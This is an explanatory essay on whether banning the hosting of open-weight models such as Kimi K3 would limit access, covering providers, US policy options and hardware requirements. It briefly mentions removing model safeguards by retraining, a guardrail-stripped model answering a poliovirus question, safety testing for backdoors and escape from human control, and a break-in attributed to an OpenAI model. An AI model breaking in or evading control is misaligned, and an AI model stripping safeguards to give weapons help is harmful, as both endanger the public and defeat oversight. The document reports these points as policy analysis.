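# Banning the hosting of open-weight AI models: who could still run them, and what the ban would achieve

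## Open-weight models, the companies that serve them, and the argument for acting on those companies

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have copied the files, the developer cannot take them back, so a government that wants fewer people to use the model has to act on something other than the files. One option is to act on the companies that run the model on their own machines and sell access to its answers. A hosting ban would forbid these companies to offer the model but leave the files public. The argument for a ban rests on the fact that the largest models need machines few people own.

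### Weights, tokens and accelerators

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is essentially a huge collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model can predict how a text continues, as Scientific American explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights hold most of what the model has learned. Someone who has the file of weights, a free program to run it and a powerful enough computer has a working copy of the model.

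The model handles text in tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word. Notebookcheck estimates that a million tokens come to roughly 857,000 English words. To write an answer, the computer runs the text so far through the weights, gets a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds, and each round in a large model requires billions of multiplications.

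An ordinary processor can do this arithmetic, but slowly. Accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), are chips built for it. They carry out thousands of multiplications at once and have very fast memory attached. If the weights don't fit in that memory, the chip sits idle most of the time while they load from somewhere slower, so operators spread a big model over several connected accelerators.

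Training is a separate and far larger job than inference, which means running the finished model. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts a frontier training run at millions of GPU-hours over weeks or months, which a developer does once per model generation. People who download the weights get the trained model for free but still have to pay for inference, and a hosting ban concerns only inference.

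### Why nobody can recall a published file

American AI companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Customers send text and get text back, and the company can close an account, change the model or shut it down. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control over the copies people download. A download site can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. They can run them without a password from the developer or an internet connection, and can share them by any means of transferring files. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 statement for the company that released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

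The developer's safeguards don't reliably survive release. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, notes that a developer may train its model not to hack, but anybody can download the weights and retrain it to hack. A licence can forbid such use, and a court may enforce the licence, but nothing in the file checks who is running it or why. A foreign government has even less control because it cannot stop the release, a point that Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* makes about US regulators and Chinese laboratories.

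"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". An open-source release also includes enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer built the model, though researchers still disagree about how much that should be. The difference hardly matters for a hosting ban, since the weights are what a person needs to run the model.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

The running example here is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open model in the world, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and they take up more than a terabyte even when compressed. K3 is a mixture of experts, which means that much of the model is divided into blocks and only a few are used for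 each token. K3 uses 16 of 896, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. This reduces computation but not storage, because the next token may need any of the other blocks. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was small on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where K3 scored 57 against their 60 and 59, and the next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed by the benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, he estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and his best guess was six.

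Moonshot has since released a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot built it by training K3 further, so it has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active for each token. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* that it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions. No larger open-weight model seems to have come out by early November. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which the company previewed three days after K3's launch and promised to release openly, has 2.4 trillion parameters.

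### One request, from the user to the chip and back

Suppose a programmer in Chicago asks a coding assistant to find the fault in a program. The assistant is the application, and the company behind it may not have made the model it uses. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, for example, Dubach ran Moonshot's model inside Anthropic's coding tool. The application sends the programmer's question and the relevant code, say 20,000 tokens in all, over the internet.

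A request may go first to a routing service. The best known is OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of competing AI systems. A router typically runs no models itself and passes the request to an inference provider, a company that charges to serve models. Several providers often compete to serve the same model. Willison (2026) found seven offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day its weights were released, most at the same price for input.

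The inference provider loads a copy of the weights onto accelerators. It runs the programmer's 20,000 tokens through the model, alongside requests from many other customers, and sends back an answer one token at a time. The chips may belong to another company. Vast.ai, which rents out computing power, offers the model on eight Nvidia B300 accelerators on its page *Kimi K3*. The big cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) rent out their own chips and also sell access to models that are already running.

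The programmer pays nine cents for all this. At Moonshot's launch price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the 20,000 tokens sent cost six cents and a 2,000-token answer costs three. The price is so low because thousands of other customers share the cost of a machine that few individuals would ever buy.

Moonshot trained K3 and the download site Hugging Face distributed the file, but both had finished their work before the programmer typed anything. If Hugging Face deleted K3 tomorrow and Moonshot went bankrupt, the provider could still answer the programmer. Moonshot does keep one tie to the larger hosts through K3's licence. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected observed that the revenue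 from these agreements exposes Moonshot to American law far more than before.

One company can fill several of these roles at once. Moonshot, for example, serves K3 through its own app and API. An organisation with enough accelerators can also download the weights and run the model itself, without a router or provider. This is called self-hosting, and Dubach suggests that most users never do it.

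Moonshot has its own reasons to want outside hosts. Three days after launching K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets the model run on capacity other companies have already built, so their data centres become part of its distribution system. In Chan's view, American export controls on advanced chips make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers but don't fully explain why they do it.

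In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly token use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) describes a growing American industry that serves such models, tunes them for particular customers, and builds new products on them. Notebookcheck points out that many people outside the United States also reach Chinese models through American intermediaries and clouds. If those companies stopped offering the models, these users would need another way to reach them.

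### The argument in numbered premises

A choke point is a stage in a supply chain that most users must pass through and few firms control. The case for a hosting ban is that inference is a choke point for frontier-scale models, meaning open-weight models that are close to the best in ability and have roughly a trillion parameters or more.

1. Running a frontier-scale model well takes hardware that few people or organisations own.
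2. The abilities that matter stay in models of that size.
3. People without the hardware depend on businesses that have it.
4. Those businesses obey the law, and others do not take their place.
5. The people whom the ban cuts off are the ones whose access matters.

Therefore a ban on serving a model limits access to it, although the weights stay public.

"Access" here means being able to use a model at a speed and quality that make it worth having. The claim about hardware includes the word "well", so someone running a heavily compressed copy at home at a few words a minute is not a counterexample.

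The claim about size is meant to show that the limit would last. If a model small enough to run on a laptop could do next year what K3 does now, a ban on hosting K3 would delay wide access to those capabilities by only a year.

People who use open-weight models can also depend on businesses other than inference providers. For example, a person can rent accelerators by the hour and load the weights onto them. The firm that owns the chips is then renting out hardware rather than serving a model, so whether a ban covers that firm depends on how the ban is worded.

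The purpose of a ban determines whose access matters. A government might fear that a lone criminal will ask a model for help with a virus, or it might object to American companies building their products on Chinese models. A ban could stop both the criminal and the companies, or it could stop only the companies and leave the criminal running a copy on a rented machine abroad.

No one seems to have published the whole argument, so I assembled the list above from parts that different people have put forward. The part about hardware is familiar to people who work with open models. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, presenting the paper *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguished "available" models from "accessible" ones and said that people often lack the resources to host large models. A commentary on K3 in The State of AI makes a similar complaint, that publishing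 the weights leaves the model's abilities "behind the same handful of doors" as before. Both remarks describe a limit on openness rather than make a case for a ban.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, comes closest to making the legal part of the argument. The US government had set up a voluntary safety review for powerful AI models and had apparently left out open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the review should include them, and that a review is ineffective unless models that fail it are banned. As one example of the danger, MacCarthy cites a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

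MacCarthy then takes up the objection that nobody could enforce such a ban. The AI reporter Tony Peng had argued that copies of published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad downloaded the file. MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement without expecting every criminal to comply. MacCarthy argues that a bad actor would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers belonging to a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all within reach of American law. On this view, outlawed models would go underground, and ordinary companies would avoid them as they avoid other things on the dark web.

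MacCarthy's argument differs from the reconstruction in several ways. MacCarthy would ban only models that had failed a safety assessment, and calls a ban on open models in general "a terrible idea". The ban would cover download sites as well as hosts. MacCarthy also never says why a bad actor would need a cloud company's servers, which the reconstruction explains with its premises about hardware and model size. The US government has considered an order aimed more directly at hosts, which would make American companies liable for security breaches in the Chinese models they host. Mowshowitz called it a de facto ban on cloud providers serving those models. MacCarthy accepts that the main difficulty for enforcement is hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction, and looks to an agreement with China to deal with them.

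## What a ban on serving would forbid, and how it differs from other restrictions

MacCarthy's proposal would apply to both download sites and cloud companies. A hosting ban in the strict sense is narrower. It makes it illegal for a person or company in a government's jurisdiction to run a listed model and give people outside the organisation access to its answers.

In the case of the Chicago programmer, the ban would apply to the inference provider, which would have to stop selling answers from K3 whether it owned or rented its accelerators and wherever its customers were. The programmer could still legally use a provider abroad, because the ban doesn't restrict customers.

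A ban on serving requires a list of the models it covers, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two American precedents for drawing one up. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the products of a single company, the antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel it to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 the department restricted a category, connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A list modeled on the Kaspersky ban would name a specific developer, such as Moonshot, while one modeled on the car rule would cover every Chinese developer, including any founded later. Neither list would cover an American open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron, however capable it became. A government concerned with what models can do rather than where they come from would have to list them by capability,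 which would require testing them.

### Releasing a model and deploying it

The idea of regulating the running of models but not their publication goes back at least to 2024, when California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill that put safety duties on the developers of large models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, thought the bill confused two acts. It used the words "deploy" and "release" several times without defining either. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) defines releasing a model as making its weights and code available to someone else, free or for money, and deploying it as creating and running a system that uses them, as part of an application or a programming interface. Under these definitions, ChatGPT is a deployment, and Meta's publication of the Llama 3 weights was a release.

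Howard wanted the law to cover only deployment, for two reasons. The first is that weights do nothing by themselves. Howard prints the first ten numbers of Llama 3 as an illustration, and notes that the code that runs the model is under 300 lines of simple arithmetic. Harm can begin only when someone connects the model to inputs and lets its outputs affect something. The second reason is that no developer can show before release that a model will stay safe, because anyone can retrain it to behave differently. A law that required such proof would in effect forbid release. The operator of a deployed system, however, can filter its inputs and outputs, put a person in charge of it, and let testers see how it behaves.

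The practical reason seems much stronger. An inert file still matters a great deal if anybody can turn it into a working system in an afternoon, as was roughly true of the open models of 2024. Howard accepted this, and wrote that other developers could always remove a system's safeguards and that regulation "can only define legal and illegal behaviors".

If few people have the hardware to run a model, a rule about deployment limits what people can do in practice as well as what is legal. Howard didn't make this argument, and the case for a hosting ban also uses the distinction for a different purpose. Howard wanted to regulate deployment to protect open models, and proposed safety rules for systems, not a ban on serving any particular model.

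The two ideas also differ in scope. Howard saw no safety reason to treat a company's internal deployment differently from a public one. A hosting ban does treat them differently, because a company that runs K3 for its own engineers has deployed the model but not served it.

### The other things people call a ban

American politicians and journalists use "ban" for several measures that would affect an inference provider very differently. The table uses K3, whose weights are already public, as the example.

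| Measure | Who has to change what they do | Could an American provider still sell access to K3? | Could an American company still run K3 for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing | Developers | Yes, from existing copies | Yes, from existing copies |
| Ban on downloading | Download sites and their users | Only from a copy it already had | Only from a copy it already had |
| Ban on private use | Everyone who runs the model | No | No |
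| Ban on government purchase | Agencies and often their contractors | Yes, to other customers | Yes, outside government work |
| Liability for hosts | Providers | Yes, at its own risk | Yes |
| Official warning | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting ban | Providers | No | Yes |

Every limit Congress has so far placed on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing, which is only one of the types of restriction in this table, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems within 30 days. A bill from June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have barred all federal agencies from buying or using such models without special approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. Under either measure,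 a provider can still serve DeepSeek's models to a private company.

Many analysts like purchasing rules for that reason. In an article for the Atlantic Council, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras pointed out that the government can decline to buy a product without stopping private companies from running public weights. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan and Daniel Remler, a China specialist at the Center for a New American Security, also favoured purchasing rules, along with published security findings.

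The United States has cut off public access to AI models once, and those models were closed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The order was an unpublished letter, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. One letter was enough because Anthropic controlled all access to the models. To do the same to K3, the department would have had to reach every company with a copy and the machines to run it.

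### What Washington considered

In July 2026, a few days after K3's launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that officials had worked on four measures against Chinese models the year before. Only two of them dealt directly with hosting.

The White House's liability order would also have required American companies to guarantee the security of the Chinese models they hosted. How close this comes to a ban depends on what they would have to guarantee. A provider can reasonably promise to secure its own servers, but not that nobody will ever find a hidden flaw in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that another company trained. A lawyer who read the order as requiring the second promise would advise dropping the model. The order would have reversed the usual division of responsibility. Just Security notes that Microsoft, in its documentation, says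 models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to judge their safety.

The Commerce Department had meanwhile circulated draft rules using its powers over technology supply chains to target Chinese open models. Axios doesn't give the wording. The department's main power of this type is the ICTS programme, which it used to issue the Kaspersky and connected-car prohibitions. Just Security believes the programme could also bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. Of the four measures, this one could most easily have become a hosting ban in the strict sense.

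The department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, the list of foreign parties to which Americans may not export without a licence. A source told Axios that this would effectively cut off American access to their models, but that looks doubtful for weights that are already public. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, is on the list, and American companies still use its models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI model. A listing might be a bigger problem for the largest hosts, because K3's licence requires them to sign a contract with Moonshot.

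The fourth measure was an advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office about threats from Chinese laboratories. It would have forbidden nothing, but officials hoped it would discourage companies from using those laboratories' models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Axios names Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, as an important voice on that side. Krishnan has since left, national security hawks have gained influence, and K3 gave them a new argument. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, still opposes restrictions and accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. One of Axios's sources said those laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months.

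### Where matters stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal rule prohibited American companies from serving Chinese open-weight models to private customers. The government had several chances after July to move towards such a rule, but took a different action each time.

In August the White House settled its framework for testing powerful models. Companies may submit closed models for review before release, and the unpublished text says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for K3 and that officials were negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately. American officials accuse Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but by mid-October those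 negotiations had produced no Entity List designations over it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes US policy as a combination of purchasing bans, technical defences at American laboratories and support for American open models.

In November, the administration discussed a milder idea, which was to require companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Head Topics' *Trump administration weighs requiring US firms to disclose Chinese AI model use*, a repost of a Reuters story, describes the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The government also used a Chinese model itself, from Alibaba, to help the public search proposed regulations on one of its websites.

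A new export rule of 16 November requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, not to stop American providers from serving downloaded Chinese models to American customers.

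Four days later Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their report goes further than any other official document so far, but it does not propose a hosting ban. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main ones among its twelve proposals. The chairmen want the government to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, and extend to other developers an order that already keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they also want public computing power for American open-weight developers, because they found no American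 model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. That finding may explain why they did not propose a hosting ban. In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they had already acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models for practical reasons, and had asked for tailored safeguards in high-risk uses.

### Dean Ball's alternative: frighten the customers, spare the hosts

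The day after K3's launch, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, predicted in a post that the administration would find a way to discourage Chinese models without banning anything. In the post, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, Ball called talk of banning open source "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion". The method Ball described is to direct every agency to issue "soft law", meaning guidance and warnings that aren't binding but that regulated companies would find risky to ignore. Ball's example is a Federal Reserve bulletin that reports possible backdoors in Chinese models. The bulletin "needn't be that well justified", as long as it creates enough doubt to make every regulated enterprise back off.

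Ball would not extend the pressure to the big cloud companies, because if they grew too nervous to serve Chinese models, startups would move to "sketchier providers". Ball thinks the best policy would leave banks and hospitals too worried to use the models but reputable clouds still willing to host them.

Ball's plan is almost the reverse of a hosting ban, which removes the supply and leaves customers free to look elsewhere. It would reduce demand among the customers who are easiest to scare off, and keep the supply where American authorities can see it. That suits Ball's aim of limiting American business's dependence on Chinese models. It would do nothing about dangerous users, who would ignore Federal Reserve bulletins. Ball wasn't much concerned about such users yet, and thought that models of K3's ability made the world a bit more dangerous but not noticeably so.

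There is some evidence that doubt alone can change what companies do. Mint reports that Cursor, the coding company whose Composer 2 model is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". No law required this, but SpaceX, which develops its own models, had bought Cursor in August, so Cursor may have had other reasons to switch.

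The obvious objection to the plan is that agencies would issue warnings whether or not they had good evidence, and companies that noticed would trust the next warning less. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* also points to Ball's employer, which sells closed models and faces price competition from Moonshot. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes Ball's wider view of open models but agrees that hosts are useful, arguing that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. They can do this only while they are allowed to serve the models.

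### Making access depend on a test

Another group of proposals would let a company serve a model once it has passed a safety test. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would apply this rule to all models, American and Chinese, open and closed. Testers would look for dangerous hacking and biological-weapons abilities, and for signs that a model could escape human control. Regulators could withdraw a model from the American market if later tests found a flaw. The tester might be an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, or a network of auditors under the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI. Just Security takes the government's preliminary analysis of K3 as evidence that such reviews are feasible. It answers the complaint that China would never submit its models by noting that China itself screens models before the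 public may use them.

MacCarthy supports the same condition and argues that making access to the American market depend on passing would give China a reason to cooperate on safety in its talks with the United States. The condition would also cover American open models, such as the version of Muse Spark that Meta plans to release.

For a model that fails, this amounts to a hosting ban, so much depends on what the test measures. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also proposes testing before restrictions, but it would measure different things: how easily users can talk a model out of its safeguards, how easily attackers can hijack it, whether it contains backdoors, and whether it shows "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". On the evidence so far, according to the article, no Chinese model would come close to passing. A test that fails models for repeating Beijing's official line on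 Taiwan will exclude most Chinese models whether or not they are dangerous, much like a ban by country.

This second plan would also start out voluntary. The government's standards institute would write the tests, cloud companies would adopt them to satisfy their customers, and federal buyers would follow. The Commerce Department would then use the results to justify a binding rule about particular models, developers or uses. Just Security argues that a rule backed by published evidence would be more likely to survive in court.

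Any such test is harder to rely on with open weights, because somebody can strip the safeguards from a model after it has passed. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. I think a better reply is that a regulator can require a host to serve only the version that passed, and can inspect the host's machines. It can't do this with everybody who has downloaded the weights, so if a test is to have any effect after release, hosts are the natural place to enforce it.

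### Hard cases

The definition speaks of giving outsiders access to a model's answers, and real businesses don't always fit it neatly.

The ban would not apply to a firm that runs the model only for its own staff. Head Topics reports that Thomson Reuters runs a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure, which would be allowed if only employees use it. Airbnb says that its Chinese models run only through approved American service providers. Those providers would have to stop, and Airbnb would have to run the models itself or switch to other models. The law would also have to define what counts as one organisation. If a hundred startups could buy a machine together and call themselves one organisation, the ban would not achieve much. A rule based on common ownership would prevent this and still let a company serve its subsidiaries.

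**A product with the model inside.** Airbnb uses Qwen to power its customer service agent. If Airbnb moved the model to its own machines, it would be serving Qwen, because a guest who asked about a refund would still be an outsider getting an answer from the model. Banning this seems harsh, since the guest probably can't get help with a virus from a refund assistant. But a general exemption for products would also cover chat apps, which would defeat the ban. Legislators could exempt only products that confine the model to a narrow task, but they would then have to justify excluding companies like Cursor, whose customers can ask for almost any piece of software. The definition is clearer when outsiders never interact with the model. For example, a bank that uses K3 to sort its post is not serving K3 to the people who wrote the letters.

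If a ban covered only a model's original weights, a provider could escape it with a few hours of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further to change its behaviour. Howard describes Dolphin, a derivative of Qwen 2 whose makers used about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. The original model's answers described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China, while Dolphin's described it as a sovereign state. California's legislators had considered a rule under which a developer would stop being responsible for its model once somebody else had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the original computation. Dolphin's fine-tuning used about 1/800 of that amount, so a hosting ban on Qwen 2 with the same threshold would also cover Dolphin.

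Howard thought it wrong to hold Qwen's developers responsible for Dolphin's output. That objection is weaker against a hosting ban, which holds the host responsible for what it chooses to serve. The bigger problem is that Qwen models are the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review, so a ban that covered all their descendants would affect a large part of open-model development. Most of those derivatives are presumably far below frontier scale, so a minimum size would exempt them.

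**Renaming a model** should make no difference if the ban applies to the weights. Proving that the renamed model is a banned one is harder. An inspector can recognise an untouched copy by its checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, but changing a single weight changes the checksum. If the weights have been changed, the inspector has to either get into the provider's servers to compare them directly or infer the model's origin from its answers. The House committees investigated how companies repackage Chinese models. A duty to disclose the base model, like the one the administration discussed in November, would help even if its purpose was only to embarrass companies.

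Suppose a university runs K3 for its students and lets outside researchers use it for free. The students arguably belong to the organisation but the researchers don't, so serving the researchers would be illegal even though nobody pays. A government could exempt free services if its aim were to keep American business from depending on Chinese models. The exemption would make little sense if the government feared what a stranger might do with the model, because a dangerous user could use a free service too.

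A ban on serving would not by itself stop a router such as OpenRouter from passing an American customer's request to a provider in Singapore, because routing a request is not serving the model. Legislators who wanted to prevent this would have to ban the routing as well. Firms that rent out bare chips raise a similar question about what counts as serving, since they may not know which model a customer has loaded.

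### Download sites as another point of control

A ban on distributing weights would affect people who run models for themselves, whom a hosting ban misses. Download sites are also more concentrated than one might expect. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied llama.cpp, a free program for running models on one's own computer that many other tools depend on. The founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Hugging Face is now involved in distributing the models, in converting them into the format the program needs, and in the program's default way of fetching them. Lee and colleagues say that this approaches an "obligatory passage point", a sociologist's term for a place that everyone has to go through. They also cite Gorwa and Veale, who argue that sites like Hugging Face could be fair points of regulation if they had outside help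 in analysing what they host.

However, people rely on download sites such as Hugging Face mostly for convenience. They need the site only once, whereas running the model takes a large machine for every answer. Removing K3 from Hugging Face today would mainly inconvenience newcomers, who would have to find another source and check that nobody had tampered with the file. A download ban would work best in the first hours after a release, before many copies exist, but a government that wanted to test the model first would not yet know whether to impose one. Sharma warns that a download ban might also be unlawful in the United States.

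## The hardware needed to run a frontier-scale model, and what it costs

The case for a hosting ban starts from the premise that few people or organisations own the hardware to run a frontier-scale model well. A machine needs enough memory to hold the model's weights, and it must read that memory quickly, because reading speed usually limits how fast the model can generate an answer. Anyone can estimate both requirements from figures that developers publish, and compare the estimates with measurements of Kimi K3 on machines ranging from a stack of Macs to a server rack.

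### How much memory the weights need

The memory that a model's weights take up is a simple product:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits per parameter, which for K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 TB. Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits, usually making the model a little worse. Moonshot rounded most of K3's weights to 4 bits. According to its launch post, *Kimi K3*, it did this from the first stage of fine-tuning onward, so the model learned to work with the rounded weights. The 4-bit files are therefore the full-quality version of K3.

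Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the format adds an 8-bit scale for every group of 32 parameters. That brings the average to 4.25 bits per parameter, so 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.49 TB (2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8). The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 TB (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

The difference comes from parameters that Moonshot left at 16 bits. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists them on its model page *Kimi K3*. They include the attention parameters, which relate each token to the ones before it, and several smaller components. These parameters add little to the file size but slow the model down a lot.

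### What a mixture of experts saves

K3 passes each token through 93 layers in turn. In 92 of them, a small component called a router scores that layer's 896 blocks, known as experts, and picks 16 to process the token. Each of these layers also has two shared experts that process every token.

Based on the dimensions in Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, each expert has about 33 million parameters (3 × 3,584 × 3,072). With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98 per cent of the model. Each token uses 16 experts per layer, or 48.6 billion parameters in total. Moonshot says 104 billion parameters are active for each token, so the other 55 billion must be in the parts that every token uses. Storing the experts at 4.25 bits per parameter and everything else at 16 takes 1.56 TB, which matches the size of the published files.

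The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so a computer that kept the experts on disk and loaded them as needed would spend most of its time waiting for the disk.

### Which machines can hold K3

A machine also needs working memory for context, because the model stores intermediate results as it reads and writes so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. K3 needs relatively little of this memory, since only 24 of its layers store something for every token and the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. Before the release, *Kimi K3*, a recipe from the developers of the free model-serving program vLLM, estimated that the model would need at least 1.68 TB of memory in total.

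A machine with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators has 2.3 TB of accelerator memory, 288 GB on each. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), this is the smallest Nvidia machine that can serve Kimi K3, which can "barely fit". The slightly older B200 has at most 192 GB. Eight of them hold 1.54 TB, less than the weights alone take up, so an operator needs 16.

Sixteen of the still older H200 chips also work. A user who posted a deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page ran K3 on two eight-chip H200 machines within about a day of its release. After the weights were loaded, the machines had enough memory left for 309,000 tokens of context, less than a third of the longest conversation K3 can handle. The setup took some skill. The user gave up on vLLM because of a memory fault, then got a rival program working after fixing two configuration problems.

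### Smaller and rougher copies

People who can't afford this much memory can compress the model further. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, offers K3 in several sizes. It measured how often each copy's top prediction for the next token matched the original's, and reports the results in its guide *Kimi K3*. The match rate was 90 per cent for the 861 GB copy, 84 per cent for the 711 GB copy and 79 per cent for the smallest, at 594 GB.

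A different choice isn't always a mistake, since "big" often works as well as "large". But one wrong symbol can break a program, and an agent that works for hours has many chances to go wrong. File size is also a poor guide to quality. Unsloth tested another group's 619 GB copy and found that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 21 times worse than that of Unsloth's own 594 GB copy. The result favors Unsloth, but anyone can download both files and repeat the test.

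The 594 GB copy needs about 610 GB of memory. Unsloth says it can run on a Mac Studio, Apple's compact desktop computer, connected to a second device with 128 GB. The largest Mac Studio has 512 GB, and Unsloth is investigating whether it can shrink the model below that size without damaging it. If it can, a rough copy of K3 would nearly fit on one desktop computer.

Models at the lower end of frontier scale need much less memory. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, takes 610 GB in full and 350 GB at about 2 bits, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*. It is no longer close to the best models in ability, but if a model of its size were, the hardware barrier would be much lower.

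### How fast one person can get an answer

A computer reads a prompt many tokens at a time, so the limit at that stage is how much arithmetic it can do. It writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token it has to read all the weights that the token uses. At this stage the limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the memory can deliver per second, as Willison explains in a note on desktop AI machines. For one user:

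tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

K3 uses 137 GB of weights per token. The 55 billion parameters that every token uses are stored at 16 bits each and account for 111 GB, while the experts chosen for the token, at 4.25 bits per parameter, add 26 GB. Applying 4.25 bits to all 104 billion active parameters would give 55 GB, which is too low by a factor of about two and a half.

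A server with a memory bandwidth of 500 GB per second can therefore generate at most 3.6 tokens per second, compared with nine under the quick estimate. Compressing the 16-bit parameters raises this limit. Unsloth's 1.51 TB copy stores some of them in 8 bits with almost no measurable loss, which cuts the data read per token to about 87 GB and raises the limit to nearly six tokens per second.

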